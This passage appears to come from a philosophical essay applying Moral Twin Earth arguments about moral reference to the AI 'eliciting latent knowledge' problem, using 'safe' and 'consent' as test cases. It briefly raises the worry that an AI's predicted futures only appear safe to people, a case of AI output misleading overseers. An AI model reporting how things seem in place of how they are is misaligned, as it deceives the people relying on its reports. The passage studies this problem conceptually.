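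Dowell also describes a theory, adapted from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which speakers' impressions about such cases count for nothing. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. Most slaps are false alarms, but a slap still means danger, because taking cover helps the other beavers only when danger is there. What a word refers to similarly depends on what has kept its use worthwhile, whether or not its users know what that is. If the story stipulates that different properties have done this for the two communities' moral words, it has already stipulated that the words differ in reference. (Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the judgements behind their argument against a different critic, Jorn Sonderholm.)

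Dowell's reply is a strong defence against this objection, but it doesn't show that any single property regulates "good" among human beings, which Boyd's theory also requires. It also can't help someone who has to decide what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the facts about what is right and about what is right in the local sense, but still has to decide which to consult. When "water" had two senses, a reporter could give both answers, and the person asking could usually tell which one mattered. But someone who asks whether to break a promise, and hears that it is right in one sense and wrong in the other, still doesn't know whether to break it.

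### "Are the people safe?" and "did they consent?"

Christiano and colleagues worried most about predicted futures in which people only appear to be safe and happy. The questions someone would ask about such a future differ in how far causes settle the answer:

| Question | What causes settle | What they leave open | Whose beliefs help determine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the vault? | Almost everything | A few borderline stones | Nobody's |
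| Is there a recession? | What happened to output and jobs | How large a fall counts | Nobody's beliefs about recessions |
| Is there money in the vault? | Who issued the notes, and which rule people accept | Very little | Those of the society that uses the notes |
| Are the people safe? | How likely each harm is | Which harms count, and how much risk is too much | Nobody's belief that they are safe |
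| Did they consent? | What they heard, understood and said | How much understanding and freedom is enough | Those of the people who were asked |
| Is this a good future? | What happens in it | Possibly which property "good" names | Disputed |

Whether people are safe depends largely on physical conditions, but past uses of the word "safe" don't settle how much risk it allows, because people accept very different risks in a mine and in a nursery. Suppose an AI predicts that each of 50 people in a building has a 0.2% chance of dying tomorrow, independently of the others. The chance that at least one dies is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 9.5%. One person might call each of them safe, and another might deny that the group is safe, so a reporter does better to give the figures. Whatever threshold people choose, the variable for whether the 50 *feel* safe is the wrong match, as it was for the diamond,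 because a hidden gas leak would endanger them without changing it.

"Consent" needs more care because whether someone consented depends partly on what she believed. Suppose a patient signed a form before a surgeon removed one of her kidneys. A camera could record the signature, but whether she knew that she would lose a kidney is a fact about her beliefs, so a human-belief variable is the right one to consult for it. Her belief that she *consented* doesn't settle whether she did, because a patient whom the surgeon had deceived about the operation might sincerely say that she had agreed to it.

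Even complete knowledge of the patient's mind might not settle whether she consented. Thomasson discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that the conditions for a contract always have exceptions, such as signing under duress, and that judges extend them to new cases by comparison with old ones. Consent seems to work in much the same way. If the patient understood the operation but her brother had threatened to evict her unless she gave him the kidney, an AI can report the signature, what she knew and the threat. But people may not yet have decided whether the threat was serious enough to cancel her consent.
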